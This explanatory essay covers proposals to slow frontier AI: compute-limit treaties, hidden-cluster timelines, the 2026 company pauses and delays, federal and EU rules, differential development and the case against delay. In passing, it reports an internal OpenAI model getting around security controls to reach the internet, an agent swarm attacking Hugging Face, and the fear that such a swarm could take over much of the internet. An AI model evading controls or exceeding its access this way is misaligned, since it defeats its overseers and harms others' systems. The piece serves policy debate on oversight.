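### Secret projects and falling compute needs

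Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would take about two years to perform 10^24 operations. The same assumptions give the times for larger hidden clusters:

| Hidden H100s | Time to reach 10^24 operations | Time to reach 10^26 operations | Chance of staying hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 years | 200 years | High |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 3.2 years | Unclear |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 4 months | Probably low |
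| 100,000 | 3 hours | 12 days | Very low |

A government with 1,000 hidden chips could secretly break the limit within two weeks. But to train a model at California's frontier threshold, it would need either several years or a site that foreign intelligence agencies could probably find. Because the limit is low, some violations could occur before anyone reaches a dangerous scale.

That room shrinks as developers learn to do more with less. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of capability falls to a third each year. At that rate, the time until a capability fits under the limit is:

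years = ln(operations needed now ÷ limit) / ln(3)

A model that now takes 10^26 operations to train would take 10^24 after 4.2 years. By then, 16 unregistered chips could train a model in about a week that now takes them two years.

The treaty would therefore also ban research that makes frontier training more efficient. If the ban halved the pace of this progress, the limit would hold for more than eight years instead of four. The ban would apply to only thousands or tens of thousands of people, since few have the necessary skills. But a researcher can have an idea without a large data center, and a single discovery could undo years of restraint. The transformer, the design behind modern chatbots, saved about as much computing as two years of ordinary progress.

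This is probably the treaty's weakest part, and waiting makes it weaker. Scher and colleagues wanted a halt before AI could do much of AI research, because such systems could find ways around the limits on hardware. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says AI is already speeding up progress across the industry by helping to build newer systems.

A country could also leave the treaty openly. The draft lets countries keep their chips so that people can go on using today's AI, but a country that left could use those chips to resume training quickly. If governments destroyed the chips and the factories that make them, rebuilding might take a decade or more, giving others much longer to respond. Scher and colleagues rejected that option as too costly.

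### Who would control the halt

The treaty would give the United States and China great power over AI everywhere. They would initially be the only members of its governing council, and each could veto the other's proposals, including any to loosen the limits. A government could also turn the authority to track researchers and inspect computers against its critics.

Scher and colleagues reply that the race threatens freedom more than the treaty does, because whoever built an obedient superintelligence might gain unrivaled power. They think one to ten people could end up controlling it. They add that governments already inspect nuclear sites and restrict the publication of nuclear research. Their argument is persuasive if such a system is likely to arrive soon. If it's far off or impossible, the treaty would create new surveillance powers to prevent something that wouldn't have happened.

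People who reject technology altogether would still need it to enforce the halt, which would depend on satellites, intelligence agencies, chip registers and governments able to search private buildings. Kaczynski wanted to destroy the society that makes these possible, and even a partial collapse would make a halt harder to police. To get this treaty, someone who opposes both AI and surveillance would have to accept more surveillance, at least of chip owners and AI researchers.

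The main obstacle is that neither the US nor the Chinese government wants a halt. In September 2026, President Trump rejected even a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. China's state-run Global Times called Amodei's proposal for a slowdown an attempt to preserve American dominance.

At a summit that month, the two governments agreed to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents and to hold further discussions, but neither promised to train smaller models. The hotline fits the suggestion by Scher and colleagues to begin with transparency and confidence-building, as arms control has often done.

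### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in September, its second pause in two months, after an internal model got around security controls and gained unauthorized access to the internet. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that the company said the pause had a "real competitive cost" and complained that it didn't know whether its rivals followed comparable standards.

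Earlier that month, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, had proposed slowing the whole industry. He was worried about AI building AI, and about the swarm of OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face. He thought a more capable swarm might be able to take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months. His plan had three steps:

1. Each frontier company lets independent evaluators work inside it with roughly the access of an employee.
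2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from governments where the law requires it.
3. Democratic governments try to reach verifiable agreements with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the first step, and OpenAI soon did the same. thezvi writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the evaluators have been useful but haven't received the full access promised, partly because the companies have trade secrets to protect. That is a serious limitation, since Amodei's later steps depend on someone being able to check what companies are doing.

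On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model from November to January. He said the company wanted time to align the model better and to protect its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that no incident prompted the decision. Dozens of engineers moved from making models more capable to working on safety and security, and more than 100 other employees were due to follow. But smaller research projects continued, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

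How much the delay achieves depends heavily on those projects. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) uses a forecasting model to estimate that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because continuing research would make up about 94 percent of the lost time. Eli Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, thinks the model slightly underestimates the postponement, but even a week would be very little.

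Anthropic also promised to experiment with waiting 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it to make later models more capable. This should have more effect than the pretraining delay because it applies to every such model. Lifland expects that if the wait stayed in force throughout AI's takeover of AI research, it would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks.

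A wait of 60 to 90 days, which Amodei wants the law to require, would delay the same milestones by about two months and by three and a half to five months. These figures are medians of very uncertain forecasts, which generously assume that the wait starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. A company that waited alone might also lose its lead to one that didn't.

Investors didn't seem to mind the delay. Anthropic's shares rose 16 percent on the day of the announcement, according to UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*, a longer Chinese version of its report. Other good news that day, including the company's addition to a major stock index, may explain the rise, but the rise still suggests that a company can slow down a little without an immediate penalty.

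### Which limits bind anyone?

Most of the restraint of 2026 was voluntary:

| Measure | What it involves | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's delay and waiting period | Later training and slower use of new models in research | Only Anthropic |
| OpenAI's pauses | Temporary halts to some training and testing | Only OpenAI |
| White House accord of September 2026 | Internal controls and outside auditors | Nobody |
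| U.S.–China dialogue | Talks and an incident hotline | Nobody |
| California's SB 53 | Published safety plans and incident reports | California's attorney general |
| EU AI Act | Risk assessment, risk reduction and incident reports | The European Commission |

The two laws bind companies, but neither limits how capable a model may become. Under SB 53, California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2 percent of annual revenue for the large companies the law singles out. thezvi adds that Anthropic wrote a separate safety framework to comply with SB 53 alongside the policy it already had. A company can evidently satisfy the law with a different document from the one it uses to run its business.

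The European Union has stronger powers. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its developer used more than 10^25 operations to train it. The Commission can fine the developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide revenue and can order it to withdraw a model from the European market. Losing Europe would hurt any of the leading companies, but the Commission can't stop an American company from training a model in Texas and using it there.

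In the United States, a federal law could strengthen state rules or cancel them. Anthropic's position drew suspicion in October, when a draft bill it was promoting in Congress became public. UA.News reports that one of the company's chief lobbyists then promised to revise the bill, including the parts on whether federal rules would override state ones. Amodei now says a federal law should set a minimum and states should be free to go further in most areas.

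### What a binding law might say

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes five principles for a federal law. Companies would have to assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using it internally, submit to outside testing, and admit embedded evaluators. The law would also impose a speed limit on AI that improves AI and hold back the most capable models if safety hadn't kept up. The government could block a model's release or its training.

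The last principle could work in two ways. A law could cap the computing that companies use for research on more capable AI, or it could forbid them to pass certain levels of capability without adequate safeguards. Amodei prefers the second, which restricts only models that seem dangerous, while Lifland prefers the cap. Experts will dispute whether safeguards are adequate, because the science of assessing these risks is immature. Computing is easier to measure, but a cap would also slow harmless research, and regulators would have to lower it as algorithms improved.

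Hours after Amodei's essay appeared, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argued for limits on how far a superintelligence may surpass people's abilities. The limits could rise as safety methods improved. OpenAI thinks even a perfectly aligned system could end up beyond human control, a concern close to Kaczynski's argument about decisions too complex for people to make.

OpenAI suggests setting the limits partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of eight is on average as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options, so a lower perplexity means better prediction. The measure is precise, but OpenAI's chief scientist concedes that companies calculate it differently. Developers can also teach a model to plan or use tools without improving its prediction of text, so the model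 could become more dangerous while its perplexity stayed the same. OpenAI would also use other tests. UA.News points out that OpenAI doesn't say what role governments should have or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

AI companies may not be allowed to agree among themselves to slow down, because a court could treat the agreement as an illegal cartel. OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be lawful. Limits set by legislation would avoid this problem.

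David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, accused Anthropic in 2025 of seeking rules that would keep out competitors. Some critics later said the same of the employees' letter. The economist Alex Tabarrok replies that industries usually capture their regulators slowly and out of public view, whereas the public is already watching AI closely. Amodei says the rules he proposes should apply only to companies at or near the frontier, but he leaves a regulator to set the threshold, so smaller companies could still face them.

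### Building the protections first

Differential technological development means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect people from the dangers. Nick Bostrom proposed it in a 2002 paper on existential risks. Even if people eventually develop every important technology, as he conjectured, they could still influence the order in which the technologies arrive. With nanotechnology, for example, he wanted defenses in place before many countries could attack with it.

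The aim is to shorten the time that people spend unprotected:

unprotected time = date the protection is ready − date the danger arrives

Suppose a dangerous AI system will arrive in 2029, but researchers will not learn how to control such systems until 2032, leaving people unprotected for three years. If governments delayed the system by one year and funding brought the research forward by two, researchers would know how to control the system when it arrived in 2030.

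Protective work includes studying what happens inside AI models, building monitors that catch misbehavior, and repairing software before attackers can exploit it. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, thezvi would also use the time gained from slower development to train independent auditors and design institutions for governing superintelligence. Someone who distrusts AI could support almost all of this without giving up any other technology.

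Safety research can also speed up the development of dangerous AI. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and developers train the model to produce the kind those people prefer. Researchers developed the method partly to make AI follow human intentions, but Sterri and Skjelbred observe that it has arguably been crucial in making chatbots useful enough to sell. The revenue pays for more capable models.

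Safety research can also speed up AI, so it helps only if it brings protection forward by more than it brings the danger forward. Research that brings protection forward by 12 months gains people 8 months if it brings the danger forward by 4, but loses them 6 if it brings the danger forward by 18. Nobody can measure these effects reliably in advance, but some cases are clearer than others. A method for detecting deception probably speeds up AI less than one that makes models better at completing customers' tasks.

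Scher and colleagues doubt that defenses can keep up unless AI development halts. Some attacks, possibly including biological weapons, may always cost less than defending against them. Even where defenses eventually prevail, there may be a dangerous period before anyone has installed them. Scher and colleagues are also skeptical of using AI to do the safety research, because any system capable of solving the problem may already be dangerous.

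Their objection is strongest against relying on protection alone. Differential development also includes slowing dangerous technology, and a halt would be an extreme form of that. Protective research is worth funding whether or not governments agree to a halt, but how much it reduces the risk depends on how much time researchers have.

### The case against slowing down

People who oppose restraint argue that delay leads to more deaths. Amodei, who wants only a modest slowdown, takes this argument seriously. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he thinks AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years.

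A rough calculation shows how much a delay would have to reduce the risk from AI to save lives overall. About 60 million people die each year. If AI would prevent a third of those deaths, each year of delay would mean 20 million more deaths, or a quarter of 1 percent of the 8 billion people alive. A one-year delay would then save more lives than it lost, on average, if it reduced the chance that AI kills everyone by more than a quarter of a percentage point. A 30-year halt would have to reduce it by more than 7.5 points. If the risk without a halt were 10 percent, the halt would need to remove more than three-quarters of it.

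This calculation probably exaggerates the harm of delay, because it assumes that the cures would arrive immediately and that the halt would block all of them. The draft treaty would let people keep using existing models and could exempt medical AI. The calculation also leaves out future generations, who could still have the cures after a delay but not after extinction. Still, it gives a good reason to reject delays that don't reduce the risk. A pause without any safety research would lead to preventable deaths and probably leave the danger unchanged.

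Amodei made a related objection to earlier calls for a pause. He writes that AI models in 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of powerful ones, so extra time would have helped little. He thinks researchers can learn a great deal from current models, and that an extra year or two could now greatly reduce the risk. Scher and colleagues argue against delaying a pause further because nobody can tell how close the dangerous point is. Once someone has trained a dangerous model, governments would also have to control who runs it, which would require much more intrusive monitoring.

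The other main argument is that if careful developers slow down, less careful ones will take the lead. Amodei opposes a pause partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He would keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China and do more to stop the theft of American models, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Such controls could lengthen the American lead and so allow a longer slowdown, but they could also make China less willing to cooperate. thezvi thinks the lead is already large enough that fear of China isn't a strong objection to slowing down.

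Who builds a superintelligence first matters much less if nobody can control it. Lifland expects making it safe to take many years, far longer than the American lead will last, and concludes that the United States probably has to reach an agreement with China. He would pause research on more capable AI as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If China insisted on racing, he would resume the research, but only as fast as the United States needed to avoid losing.

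Amodei and Lifland therefore disagree mainly about how long it will take to make AI safe. If it takes a year or two, the United States might be able to slow down alone and stay ahead, but an American slowdown won't be enough if it takes ten. Amodei also thinks that AI's benefits count against a pause and that companies can build it safely, so an agreement with China might not change his mind. thezvi wants him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included every relevant country.
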